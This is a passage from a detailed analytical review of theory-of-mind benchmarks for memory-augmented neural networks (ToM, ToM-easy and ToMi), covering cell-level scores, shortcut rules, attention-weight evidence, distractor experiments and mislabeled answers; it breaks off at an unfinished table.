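Later researchers have not agreed on which convention ToMi follows. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes its containers as opaque and says that a character knows an object's new location only if present when the object is moved. The prompts in *Think Twice* (2023) instead state that a character in a room knows where every object in it is, and that characters can re-enter. *PICTURE* (2026) includes a prompt with much the same rules. A better solution is to say in the story whether a container is transparent, so that a reader can work out what a returning character will see. In one variant in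 *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), someone moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while the person who put it in the bag is at school.

### One episode or several

Nematzadeh and colleagues generated two datasets from these stories. In ToM-easy, each story is a single episode like the ones above. In ToM, each story joins randomly chosen episodes, five for training and four for testing. Each test story has only one question, at the end. A question near the start would be easier, because it would follow fewer sentences, with fewer containers that the network could confuse with the right one.

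The episodes are four, five or seven sentences long, so a ToM test story has between 16 and 28 sentences. The same object can appear in more than one episode, in a different container each time. This makes the memory question much harder than it is in ToM-easy, because "at the beginning" means the beginning of the whole story. Le and colleagues later confirmed that the first place the story mentions for the object is the correct answer to every memory question in ToM. The sentence that answers the reality question is always among the last three, while the one that answers the memory question can be as far back as twenty-sixth from the end.

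In the 2017 study, some networks trained on only one kind of story. The 2018 networks trained on all 12 cells together, and Nematzadeh and colleagues then scored each cell separately. The same weights therefore had to handle every combination, which follows Weston and colleagues' advice for bAbI to use one model for all the tasks without tuning it for each. To succeed, a network had to exceed 95% accuracy across the whole set.

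This is still a weaker check than the one psychologists use with children, who answer the control questions about the same story as the belief question. In the 2018 benchmark, as Le and colleagues pointed out, each generated story comes with only one type of question. The scores therefore measure accuracy on reality questions and belief questions separately, not how often a network would get both right for the same story. For example, a network that picks one of the two containers at random for each false-belief story, and names it whatever the question, will score 50% on both the reality and first-order questions but never get both right for the same story. A network that guesses afresh for each question will have the same two scores but get both right a quarter of the time.

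When a network scores high on each of the four questions, the share of stories for which it gets all four right can vary less. A network that scores exactly 95% on each question gets all four right for at least 80% of stories and at most 95%. The share is 80% if no two errors fall on the same story, and 95% if the errors on all four questions fall on the same stories.

### Scores on ToM-easy and ToM

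The best version of every network got 100% on ToM-easy. On ToM, none of them succeeded:

| Network | ToM-easy | ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100% | 82.38% |
| Entity network | 100% | 93.67% |
| Relation network | 100% | 94.31% |

These are scores without distractors, the irrelevant sentences that Nematzadeh and colleagues added in a separate experiment. Judging by the averages, the entity and relation networks are nearly equal and both come close to passing. The cells in which each network fell short give a different picture:

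| Network | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | Memory question 94.4%, first-order 78.2%, second-order 42.9% | Memory question 94.3%, first-order 17.3% | Memory question 92.8%, first-order 56.4% |
| Entity network | Memory question 74.0% | Memory question 76.1% | Memory question 74.3% |
| Relation network | Memory question 39.7%, first-order 71.4% | Memory question 78.5% | Memory question 34.9%, first-order 81.8% |

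The memory network's 17.3% is its accuracy on the Sally-Anne question, which asks where Sally will look after missing the move. Elsewhere the paper gives 5.1% for what appears to be the same measurement. By either figure, the network got the benchmark's most important question wrong more than four times out of five, even though its average accuracy was above 82%.

An average over 12 cells can easily hide a failure like this. If a network gets everything right in 11 cells, it can score just 40% in the twelfth and still average 95%. Some cells are also much easier than others, because the right answer is the same for most kinds of story. Imagine a network that can find the relevant containers but pays no attention to who was in the room. It answers every first-order question with the new container and every second-order question with the old one. By the answer key, it would be right in 10 of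 the 12 cells:

$$\frac{3 + 3 + 2 + 2}{12} \approx 83.3\%$$

The numerator counts the correct cells for the memory, reality, first-order and second-order questions, in that order. The imaginary network would get every answer wrong in two cells, the first-order question after a false-belief episode and the second-order question after a true-belief episode. The memory network also did worst in those two cells, scoring 17.3% and 42.9%, and its overall average of 82% is about a point below the imaginary network's. The two don't match exactly, because the memory network also scored only 56.4% on the first-order question in second-order false-belief stories, where always naming the new container would have been correct. But its average is clearly not evidence that it was keeping track of who saw what.

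The relation network's figures don't add up. Even if it answered perfectly in the seven cells that it passed, its five failed cells would bring an equally weighted average down to

$$\frac{700 + 39.7 + 71.37 + 78.5 + 34.9 + 81.8}{12} \approx 83.9\%$$

which is more than ten points below the published 94.31%. The same calculation gives at most 81.4% for the memory network, a point below its published average, and a small imbalance in the number of questions per cell could explain that. It is much harder to explain a ten-point gap that way. The average and the cell scores may come from different runs. Le and colleagues got 94.4% when they trained a relation network on ToM themselves, so the average is probably sound and the cell scores are more doubtful.

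The entity network's figures agree almost perfectly. If all the cells count equally, its average implies an accuracy of about 99.97% in the nine cells it passed.

### Best runs and typical runs

Nematzadeh and colleagues obtained the three averages on ToM in different ways. The memory network's results varied greatly with its random starting values, so they reported the run that did best on a validation set. They averaged three runs for the entity network and reported a single run for the relation network, because they had seen little variation in either. The memory network came last even though its score was from its best validation run.

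Its typical performance was much worse, even on ToM-easy. The median run scored close to 100% on the memory, reality and second-order questions, but only about 50% on the first-order question for both kinds of false-belief story. Nematzadeh and colleagues also tried giving each character a separate memory, which reduced the variation between runs but did not raise the median in every case.

Children find second-order questions harder than first-order ones, but the memory network does worse on first-order questions. A simple explanation is that the correct second-order answer is "fridge" in both stories where Sally leaves, so a network only has to detect that she left. For the first-order question, it also has to detect whether she comes back. When stories follow fixed templates, a network can therefore need fewer distinctions to answer a question that takes a person more reasoning.

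On ToM, the memory network got worse on nearly every question. The exception was the reality question, where accuracy fell only slightly and varied less from run to run.

### Did the networks lose the past?

Every network scored below 95% on the memory question for all three kinds of story, although that question doesn't involve anyone's mental state. Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote that this was expected for the entity network, whose design favours recent events, but surprising for the others, which have only a small bias towards sentences in particular positions. In a true-belief episode, the reality and memory questions each depend on a single sentence, yet the memory network made many more errors on the memory question. They concluded that this network "cannot learn two representations" of an object, one for its initial location and one for its current one. More generally, they argued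 that all these networks handle inconsistent states poorly.

This idea is attractive because it makes false belief part of a wider problem. "The milk is in the fridge" is no longer true once Anne has moved it, but a network still needs that statement to answer a question about the past or about Sally's belief. A network that can't keep it apart from the current facts should fail at both kinds of question, and describing the failure as a lack of theory of mind in particular would be misleading.

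However, "cannot" is too strong. The best memory network scored between 92.8% and 94.4% on the memory questions in ToM, just short of the threshold, and passed every reality question, so it could usually retrieve both locations. On ToM-easy, the best run of each network answered all the memory and reality questions correctly, although the two answers differ in every story. The networks had also handled the past in bAbI, where one task has questions such as where Julie was before the park. On that task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues' memory networks that made more than one read had error rates below 2% under joint training, and Henaff and colleagues' entity network made no errors when trained on the task alone.

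The entity network's results on ToM are the clearest evidence that a memory-augmented network can hold inconsistent states. After a false-belief episode, it had to answer the first-order question with the fridge and the reality question with the pantry. It passed both tests, along with all the other belief tests, and failed only the memory questions. Since the entity network updates its memory cells before it receives the question, it must have kept enough information for both answers at once. It often lost the object's location at the start of the whole story, which could be several episodes back. This is expected from its design, because each rescaling shrinks whatever a memory cell already contains.

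The relation network's errors look different. If its cell scores are right, it failed the first-order question when Sally's belief was true and passed when it was false. A network that could use only the present state of the story would do the opposite. Its low scores on the memory question might come from a limit on its input. Santoro and colleagues' original version used only the last 20 sentences before the question, and many ToM stories are longer than that. If the 2018 version had the same limit, it could not have processed the beginning of those stories. But this would not explain why the network got 78.5% on memory questions after a false-belief episode and only 39.7% after a true-belief one, because a true-belief episode is one sentence shorter and the limit would cut off slightly less of the story.

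The three networks failed the memory question to very different degrees and probably for different reasons, so although "inconsistent states" is a good description of what the benchmark requires, the scores don't point to one shared weakness. The entity network answered the belief questions almost perfectly, but that doesn't establish that it was reasoning about beliefs. The kind of story and the kind of question together determine every correct answer, so a network that can recognise which of the three templates it is reading needs only to learn which container goes with which question. Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues equate the memory network's success with that kind of classification in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*.

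## Why the networks failed: attention maps and altered tests

The memory network did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, although children learn to answer first-order questions first. Burns and colleagues examined the network's attention weights to find out why. Nematzadeh and colleagues altered the answer key, the test stories and the size of the memory to see how the scores would change.

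### Attention for each kind of story

If the memory network worked out Sally's belief the way it follows a chain of facts in bAbI, we might expect one read to focus on her departure and the next on the last sentence about the milk before she leaves.

Burns and colleagues trained memory networks on all 12 cells of ToM and tested them on stories with distractors. They averaged the attention weights of the best model with three reads over all the test stories in each cell. For second-order questions, the averages differed by story type, and the model attended to sentences about people coming and going, such as "Sally exited the kitchen". For first-order questions, the averages were much the same for every story type, even though the right answer differs.

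Burns and colleagues concluded that the network was classifying stories by template instead of tracking what anyone believes. One cue it could use is the word "exited", which appears in both kinds of story where Sally leaves but never in a true-belief story.

### How far the word "exited" can go

The answer key shows why this sign would help with one question more than the other:

| | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
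|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "exited" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second-order answer | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |
| First-order answer | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |

A network that answers "fridge" whenever "exited" appears, and "pantry" otherwise, gets all three second-order cells right. For the first-order question, a network that relies only on whether "exited" appears can get at most two of the three cells right, because the right answers differ between the two stories where Sally leaves.

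Counting the exits doesn't help much either. Suppose each exit adds the same amount $b$ to the fridge's lead over the pantry, which starts at $a$. The first-order answers require $a < 0$, $a + b > 0$ and $a + 2b < 0$. But the first two conditions imply

$$a + 2b = 2(a + b) - a > 0$$

which contradicts the third. The network needs a second sign, such as the last sentence of the story. In the printed examples, the second-order false-belief story ends with Sally entering the kitchen, and the other two end with Anne moving the milk. A network that combined this with "exited" could answer every first-order question without representing a belief.

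In ToM, where a test story has four episodes, "exited" is a less reliable sign. If the three kinds of episode are equally common, the chance that none of the first three episodes contains an exit is $(1/3)^3$, or about 4%. A network that responded to "exited" anywhere in the story would therefore get almost every second-order question wrong after a true-belief episode. Nematzadeh and colleagues' best memory network scored 42.9% on these questions and passed the other two kinds of second-order question, roughly what we would expect if the network only sometimes ignored exits in earlier episodes.

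The second-to-last sentence in the printed examples is a more precise sign. It contains "exited" in both stories where Sally leaves, and gives the milk's first location in the true-belief story. A network with position vectors could use that one sentence to answer all the second-order questions.

The classification account alone cannot explain why the first-order scores on ToM are so low. The best network averages 50.6% across its three cells, whereas always naming the new container would give 66.7%. The network must also have had trouble telling the right container from those in the other episodes.

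### The falsified answer key

To test their account, the researchers trained networks on a deliberately wrong answer key, in which the two stories where Sally leaves have the same first-order answer. If the difficulty lay in telling these stories apart, this change should remove it. Median accuracy did rise to nearly 100% in every cell.

How much this shows depends on which answers they changed, and the two papers describe the change differently. Burns and colleagues write that they changed the false-belief answer to the object's second location. Nematzadeh and colleagues write that the two stories had the same answer, "and also the second-order question", which could mean the first-order answer key now matched the second-order one.

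| First-order key | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| False-belief answer changed | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Same as the second-order key | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

If the altered test changed only the false-belief answer, it was weak. The answer to every first-order question would be the milk's present location, so the network could treat each one as a reality question and ignore the kind of story. Success would show that the questions' wording wasn't the obstacle, but not that the network could tell the kinds of story apart.

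Matching the second-order key would be a better test, because the network would still have to separate true-belief stories from the others. It also fits Nematzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the network can learn to distinguish two of the three kinds of story "but not all three". But that conclusion holds only for typical runs, since in their best run on ToM-easy the network answered every question correctly with the true key.

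Under either description, the network learned a false account of Sally's behaviour more easily than the true one. We would expect this if a question's difficulty depends on the pattern of answers. But it doesn't prove that a network trained on the true key ignores beliefs, because a network trained from scratch has no prior knowledge of people that could make the false key harder to learn.

A natural control would give the second-order question the pattern "pantry, fridge, pantry". If the classification account is right, second-order questions should then become the hard ones. Neither paper reports this control.

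### What attention weights can establish

The attention weights raise a different problem, which is how to get from the sentences a network retrieves to the reason for its answer. With a single read, the contribution of sentence $i$ to the choice between "fridge" and "pantry" is

$$p_i\,(W_{\text{fridge}} - W_{\text{pantry}}) \cdot c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the attention weight, $c_i$ is the sentence's content vector, and $W_{\text{fridge}}$ and $W_{\text{pantry}}$ are the rows of the answer matrix for the two words. A sentence can have a large weight and still contribute nothing, if its content favours both words equally. Since "Sally exited the kitchen" names no container, it can be of general use only by changing what the later reads retrieve, and the weights alone don't show whether it does.

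The averages also don't show how attention varied from story to story. If two sentences each have an average weight of 0.5, the network may have split its attention evenly in every story, or put all of it on one sentence in half the stories and on the other in the rest. Burns and colleagues also showed weights only for the relevant sentences and only from one selected model, whereas the puzzle about first-order questions came from the typical run.

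A few months after their paper, researchers began to argue about whether attention weights can explain a network's answers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights can explain an answer, the words with high weights should also matter most by other measures, and changing the weights should change the answer. They tested the first point by comparing attention with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each word. They measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

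On the first three bAbI tasks, the average correlation was only 0.17 to 0.30 for networks that first passed the text through a recurrent network in both directions. It was 0.66 to 0.84 for simpler networks that encoded each word separately, although these were markedly worse at answering questions. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layer causes the low correlations, because it lets the vector for one word include information from all the others. The memory network is closer to the simpler design, since each memory vector contains only the words and position of one sentence. Their first result is therefore less damaging to Burns and colleagues than the paper's title suggests, at least for the first read, before the query mixes information from several sentences.

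Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention weights that left a trained network's answer almost unchanged, and often found them. In one bAbI example, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and changing the weights hardly affected the network's output when it was asked where Sandra is.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to this search. In the question-answering examples, they note, the altered attention moved to another occurrence of the right kind of word, so it isn't surprising that the answer stayed the same. More generally, Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train networks that imitated the original predictions while using different attention, but the weights differed less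 than in Jain and Wallace's search. When they fed these weights to a simpler classifier, it usually did much worse than with the original ones. On film reviews, for example, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.700 instead of 0.905. They conclude that attention can provide "an explanation; not the explanation". Their experiments covered only two-way classification, so they don't settle the matter for question answering.

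Later work hasn't settled whether attention explains a network's output. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, review dozens of studies and find that the answer depends on the task and the network's design. Attention seems more informative when a network compares two texts than when it classifies one, which is mildly encouraging for a network that compares a question with a story. But the review describes classifiers that Pruthi and others trained on gender-biased data, penalising them for attending to gendered words. The classifiers still relied on those words, but their attention weights no longer showed it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. Its experiments shift 16% to 24% of the attention in language models and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.

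The memory network's attention weights are fair evidence of which sentences it retrieved, but weak evidence of how it used them. A network that inferred what Sally missed would also need the sentence about her departure, so the second-order weights fit both the classification account and the belief-tracking account that Burns and colleagues reject.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) checks attention over the sentences of legal cases by deleting those with the highest weights and seeing whether the prediction changes. But if we delete "Sally exited the kitchen" from the false-belief story, Sally sees the move and the right answer changes too. Deletion therefore wouldn't distinguish a network that tracked her belief from one that only detected "exited", because both would switch from "fridge" to "pantry".

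A more informative test would add Sally's departure to the end of a true-belief story. Sally would watch Anne move the milk to the pantry, and then Sally would leave. Anne should still expect Sally to look in the pantry, but a network that relied on "exited" would answer "fridge". Burns and colleagues don't report such a test, and none of the benchmark's three templates includes this story.

### Adding distractors

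Nematzadeh and colleagues did change the stories in another way. They trained the networks without distractors and then inserted irrelevant sentences at random into the test stories. Before each sentence, there was a probability of 0.1 that a distractor would appear. (The paper calls this "a p% probability" with p = .1, but a literal 0.1% would put a distractor in fewer than 3% of even the longest stories, too few to cause the losses below.)

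| Network | ToM-easy | ToM-easy with distractors | ToM | ToM with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100% | 90.28% | 82.38% | 77.00% |
| Entity network | 100% | 94.61% | 93.67% | 88.63% |
| Relation network | 100% | 87.82% | 94.31% | 76.84% |

The relation network fell from first place to last on ToM. The losses on ToM-easy understate the effect of distractors, because many of its stories are too short to receive one. If episodes of four, five and seven sentences were equally common, about 42.5% of stories would get at least one distractor. If the networks still answered perfectly on stories without distractors, the memory network was wrong on about 23% of the stories with them, the entity network on about 13%, and the relation network on about 29%.

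The experiment shows that what the networks had learned depended on the exact form of the training stories. Nematzadeh and colleagues went too far in taking the losses as evidence that none of the networks could use the meaning of the sentences. The networks had never trained with distractors, so they had no opportunity to learn to ignore them, and any word that appeared only in distractors would still have its random starting vector.

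In the memory network, a distractor takes some of the attention and also pushes every earlier sentence one place further from the question. If the network relies on the second-to-last sentence, a distractor inserted just before the last sentence takes that place. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had encountered a milder version of this problem. To make the network depend less on exact positions, they randomly added 10% empty memories to the stories during training, and found a small but consistent improvement on bAbI.

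The relation network may have lost the most because it sums over all pairs of sentences. *Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) notes that it evaluates each pair independently. A story of five sentences has 25 ordered pairs, counting each sentence paired with itself. One distractor raises this to 36, so 11 of the 36 terms come from pairs unlike any in training. The network has no attention weights to reduce their effect, so its function $g$ would have to give them values near zero, and it wasn't trained to do that for distractors.

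The entity network's gates may explain its failures. In *Textual Time Travel*, Arodi and Cheung (2021) examined the gates of a model that builds on the entity network, using a story from a corrected version of ToMi. For each sentence, the gates correctly opened for the characters and places mentioned, but some also opened for unrelated ones. Arodi and Cheung suggest that this could be why distractors hurt performance, and leave the idea for future work.

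The mechanism is plausible because of the rescaling after each update, which shrinks a cell's existing content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a distractor opens a gate to 0.3 and the candidate has length one and is perpendicular to the cell's content. The old content shrinks to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.96$$

of its former size, a loss of only 4%. A fully open gate would cause a loss of 29%. A few slightly open gates would therefore do little damage, while wide-open ones could matter a great deal.

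An open gate isn't always a mistake, though, as Henaff and colleagues showed with their example of Mary and the ball. Arodi and Cheung's evidence also comes from one selected story. Forcing the gates shut during distractors and checking whether accuracy recovers would test their explanation directly.

### Shrinking the memory

Irrelevant sentences also come from the other episodes in a ToM story. Nematzadeh and colleagues could remove many of these by making the memory smaller, because the memory network keeps only the most recent sentences. When they reduced its memory from 50 sentences to 10, the best model's accuracy on first-order questions after a false-belief episode rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. Their main table gives the starting accuracy as 17.3%, which would still make the gain 80 points. Accuracy in the easiest case, the reality question in second-order false-belief stories, rose from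 98.3% to 100%.

They call this improvement artificial, because a memory of ten sentences holds at most two full episodes, which makes ToM much like ToM-easy. A false-belief episode takes up five of the ten places, leaving five sentences from earlier episodes to interfere, compared with 12 to 21 in the full memory. The smaller memory also no longer holds the beginning of the story, so the networks can't answer some memory questions from the story.

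Even if the result is artificial, it changes the interpretation of the benchmark's most striking failure. The smaller memory held fewer other episodes, but the Sally-Anne question was the same, and the network still had to name the old container after Sally missed the move. Much of the failure on ToM therefore came from interference between episodes, which is a separate problem from the confusion between similar stories that Burns and colleagues described.

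The smaller network's score in this cell doesn't show that it could tell when Sally had missed the move, because a network that always named the first container in the last episode would also do well here. Such a network would fail when Sally came back and saw the milk, but Nematzadeh and colleagues give no ten-sentence score for that case.

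## Auditing the tests: shortcuts, a stricter dataset and wrong labels

Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues had concluded from attention maps, published separately from the 2018 benchmark, that the memory network was recognising story templates. A year later, Le and colleagues wrote a short program that correctly answers every question in ToM-easy and ToM without using any information about the characters. They then built a stricter dataset, ToMi, on which the program and all three networks often failed when a belief was false. However, many of ToMi's answer labels for second-order questions were wrong.

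### Four rules that answer every question

The program looks for a cue word in the question and then picks a place from the story:

| Cue word in the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "beginning" | The first place mentioned for the milk |
| "really" | The last place mentioned for the milk |
| "look" | The last place mentioned before the last "exited" |
| "think" | The last place mentioned before the first "exited" |

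For "look" and "think", an "exited" counts only if it comes after the sentence introducing the milk ("The milk is in the fridge"). If several episodes mention the milk, it must come after the latest introduction. If no "exited" does, the answer is the last place mentioned.

Here is the false-belief story:

1. Anne entered the kitchen.
2. Sally entered the kitchen.
3. The milk is in the fridge.
4. Sally exited the kitchen.
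5. Anne moved the milk to the pantry.

The question "Where will Sally look for the milk?" contains "look", so the relevant "exited" is the last one, in sentence 4. The last place mentioned before it is the fridge, which is correct. The question "Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?" contains "think", so the relevant "exited" is the first one. That is also in sentence 4, so the answer is again the fridge, which is correct.

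The second-order false-belief story adds two sentences:

6. Anne exited the kitchen.
7. Sally entered the kitchen.

For the "look" question, the last "exited" is now in sentence 6, so the answer is the pantry, the last place mentioned before it. For the "think" question, the first "exited" is still in sentence 4, so the answer is the fridge. Both answers are correct.

A rule that only checks whether "exited" appears would get some first-order answers wrong. The program's rules succeed because they compare the position of an exit with the position of the move. They don't involve anyone's beliefs, and the program would give the same answers if we replaced every name in the stories and questions with "somebody".

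Le and colleagues write that all three networks have the capacity to capture such rules, and that their high scores on the old datasets are therefore unsurprising. But a network with that capacity may not learn the rules, as the memory network's many failed runs show. The program's perfect score shows that a network could pass the 2018 benchmark without tracking beliefs, but it doesn't show whether a network that passed had learned these particular rules.

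### What a test of belief has to require

The general principle behind the program is that nobody should be able to solve a test of theory of mind "without some input about the other agent". Le and colleagues infer this from their working definition of theory of mind, "reasoning about another agent". One can check a test by withholding the information it is supposed to require and seeing whether a high score is still possible. Other researchers had done this with questions about images, and found that models that relied only on the candidate answers did surprisingly well.

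The 2018 benchmark fails the check because its first-order question is always about the same role, the character who may leave. If the question asked where *Anne* will look in the false-belief story, the correct answer would be the pantry, because she moved the milk herself, but the program would still answer "fridge". Any rule that ignores names would therefore get some answers wrong if the benchmark asked about both characters.

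But the principle sets only a minimum. A program could use names without tracking beliefs, for instance by checking whether the character in the question is the one who moved the milk.

### The first-order failure that did not come back

Le and colleagues also retrained the three networks on the old datasets. All of them scored 100% on ToM-easy again. On ToM, the entity network scored 94.9% and the relation network 94.4%, close to the 2018 results. The memory network improved from 82.4% to 90.7%, and it now made different errors:

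| Question in ToM | Memory network, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Memory | 71.9% |
| Reality | 100.0% |
| First-order | 98.6% |
| Second-order | 95.3% |

In 2018, the best memory network nearly passed the memory questions and did worst by far on the first-order question after a false-belief episode. In 2019, the network nearly solved the first-order questions but was weak on the memory questions. Le and colleagues contacted the 2018 researchers and found no clear reason for the difference. They suggest they may have optimised the network more thoroughly. That could explain a higher average, but not why the network got worse at remembering where the object started.

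They attribute the memory errors to story length, since the first mention of an object can lie beyond the network's memory. This could not have happened in the main 2018 experiments, because Nematzadeh and colleagues chose a memory of 50 sentences to hold the whole story. If the 2019 explanation is right, the new network must have had a smaller memory.

A smaller memory might explain both changes. It would leave out most of the other episodes, and Nematzadeh and colleagues had nearly eliminated the failure on the Sally-Anne question by removing those. It would also leave out the beginning of the story, which some memory questions are about. This is only a guess, since Le and colleagues don't give the size of their memory and neither group tested the idea.

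The benchmark's most striking failure can't be a limit of the memory network's design if a trained network gets 98.6% of first-order questions right. Nematzadeh and colleagues explained the failure by saying that the network confuses the two stories in which Sally leaves, and that may still be right for a typical run.

### How the ToMi generator works

The 2018 benchmark used a separate template for each kind of story, which is why the word "exited" was such a strong clue. ToMi uses one randomised generator for every kind, which Le and colleagues describe in pseudo-code in their supplement. The generator puts two characters and an object in a room and randomly picks which character will move the object. I call the mover Anne and the other character Sally, as the pseudo-code does.

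In half the stories, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves, in random order. In the other half, Sally leaves and later enters either the same room or a different one, and Anne can move the object before, between or after these two steps. If Sally's arrival is the last event, Anne may leave just before it. This gives 12 orders of events, compared with three in the old templates. Sally leaves in all 12, so the word "exited" no longer identifies the kind of story.

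The generator rarely produces a second-order false belief by chance. Sally has to leave and enter somewhere (a probability of 1/2), the move has to fall between those steps (1/3), she has to return to the same room (1/2), and Anne has to leave before she does (1/2):

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{24}$$

By the same reasoning, 13 stories in 24 have only true beliefs and 10 in 24 have a first-order false belief. To balance the three kinds, Le and colleagues use rejection sampling, in which the program keeps generating stories and discards any of a kind it already has enough of. It determines each story's kind with an "oracle", a part of the program that records each character's beliefs as the story unfolds. A set of 999 stories, with 333 of each kind, would take about 8,000 attempts.

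The program then adds distractors. A third character may enter a room and possibly leave again, and up to two sentences state an opinion, such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen". ToMi's training stories include these distractors, whereas the 2018 networks were trained without distractors and tested with them.

Every story has six questions: one about reality, one about memory, a first-order question about each main character, and a second-order question about what each of them thinks the other believes. In one of the printed stories, Isla leaves the closet while an orange is in a blue container, and Ava then moves the orange to a green bathtub. Isla will look for it in the container and Ava in the bathtub. The old program answers "container" for both, so its answer for Ava is wrong.

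### Joint accuracy

Asking all six questions about the same story also makes a stricter score possible. Joint accuracy is the share of stories for which a model answers every question correctly:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_J(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \prod_{q \in Q_s} \mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of stories, $Q_s$ is the set of questions about story $s$, $a_q$ is the correct answer and $\hat{a}_q$ is the model's answer. The term $\mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single error makes the product zero. A model no longer gets credit for a correct answer about Sally's belief if it gives a wrong answer about the milk's location in the same story.

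| | Average accuracy on ToMi | Joint accuracy on ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 77.5% | 36.5% |
| Memory network | 77.2% | 44.3% |
| Entity network | 90.6% | 66.8% |
| Relation network | 86.0% | 57.4% |

The rules and the memory network have almost the same average accuracy, but the memory network gets more stories completely right because its errors fall in fewer stories. The other networks' errors also cluster within stories. If the entity network's errors were independent across questions, its joint accuracy would be about $0.906^6 \approx 55\%$ instead of 66.8%.

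### Mostly answering with the real location

The averages hide a sharp split between true and false beliefs:

| Network | First-order, true belief | First-order, false belief | Second-order, true belief | Second-order, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 85.45% | 12.62% | 82.67% | 17.27% |
| Entity network | 94.29% | 54.95% | 85.08% | 36.55% |
| Relation network | 96.42% | 10.40% | 95.37% | 17.81% |

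Guessing between the object's two containers would be right 50% of the time. The memory and relation networks scored far lower on false-belief questions, so they were not guessing. Their scores are what we would expect if they usually answered with the object's real location, whoever the question was about.

The networks could still retrieve the old location. On memory questions, the memory network scored 98.9%, the relation network 99.9% and the entity network 100%. In a simple false-belief story, the memory question and the question about Sally have the same answer, so a network that gets only the memory question right can retrieve the correct container but doesn't give it as the answer about Sally. This counts against the 2018 conclusion that the memory network can't represent both an object's first location and its present one. For short stories, at least, the difficulty is working out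 which of the two locations a character believes the object is in.

The mix of questions also rewards answering with the real location. Both first-order questions are about true beliefs in stories with only true beliefs and in second-order false-belief stories. In a first-order false-belief story, one is about a true belief and the other about a false belief. With equal numbers of each kind of story, five in six first-order questions would be about a true belief.

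The actual share in the 2019 test can be worked out from the memory network's scores. Its average on all first-order questions was 70.72%. If $f$ is the share about true beliefs, then

$$85.45f + 12.62(1 - f) = 70.72$$

which gives $f \approx 0.798$. The same calculation for second-order questions, where the average was 64.66%, gives about 0.725. A program that answered the control questions correctly and always gave the real location for belief questions would therefore have an average of

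$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2(0.798) + 2(0.725)}{6} \approx 84.1\%$$

This is seven points above the memory network and only two below the relation network, even though the program gets every false belief wrong. Such a program could have a joint accuracy of up to about 60%, because about 40% of the stories contain a first-order false belief. No story contains more than one, since the mover always knows where the object is. The relation network's joint accuracy of 57.4% is therefore poor evidence that it could handle false beliefs.

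Zhong and colleagues also flag ToMi as prone to shortcuts, but their evidence is weaker. They report that two rules reach 75% overall: give the last container when the question contains "really" or "now", and the first container when it contains "beginning". However, these words mark the control questions, and finding the last or first container is the proper way to answer those. Control questions make up only a third of ToMi, so more than half of the 75 points must come from belief questions, which neither rule covers.

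Of the three models, only the entity network has false-belief scores that suggest more than a preference for the real location. Le and colleagues conclude that its design, which tracks the state of the world as the story goes on, is a useful starting point for such tasks. The entity network's figures call for some caution, because its scores on the separate kinds of question imply an average of about 86%, not the published 90.6%. The memory network's scores match its published average exactly.

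### The wrong second-order answers

While examining their own model's errors, Arodi and Cheung noticed that some of the answers marked wrong were correct. In one ToMi story, Liam and Hunter are in a bedroom with a pineapple in a green cupboard. Liam leaves, and Hunter moves the pineapple to a blue pantry. The question is where Liam thinks Hunter will search for it. Liam doesn't know about the move, so the answer should be the green cupboard, but ToMi's answer was the blue pantry.

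They traced the mistakes to the oracle, which failed to update its record of beliefs when a character left before the move, as Liam did, or entered a different room afterwards. In their example of the second case, Noah leaves a pantry, Aria moves a melon, and Noah then enters the kitchen. ToMi's answer implied that Noah knew the melon's new place, although he had never gone back to see it.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common the errors are. The researchers wrote a program that works out the answers from the record of events in each story, and compared its answers with ToMi's for the 1,998 second-order questions in the test set. The answers matched for all 550 questions that ToMi marks as involving a false belief, but for only 68.0% of the other 1,448. The mismatches number about 463, or 23% of all second-order questions.

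You and colleagues say only that this gap is consistent with the errors Arodi and Cheung found, but the numbers fit closely. If all 463 were really false-belief questions, the total would be 550 + 463 = 1,013. Arodi and Cheung counted 1,036 after correcting the oracle and generating a new test set of the same size.

The wrong labels affect the 2019 scores, which seem to come from the same test set because 1,448 out of 1,998 is 72.5%, the share calculated above from the memory network's results. On the second-order questions marked as true beliefs, a model that reasoned perfectly would have scored about 68%. The relation network scored 95.37%, partly because it tended to give the real location, which matched the wrong labels.

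Joint accuracy is affected even more, because one wrong answer in the key makes a model fail the whole story. If the 463 errors fell in 463 different stories, a model that reasoned perfectly would have had a joint accuracy of about 54%. If each affected story had two errors, the same model would have scored about 77%. The entity network's 66.8% is between these two figures, so it may have scored higher than a model that made no mistakes. The 2019 joint scores therefore can't be used to judge how far any network was from solving the task.

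### The entity network after the correction

Arodi and Cheung trained the entity network on the regenerated data:

| Question | Entity network, 2019 | Entity network, corrected data |
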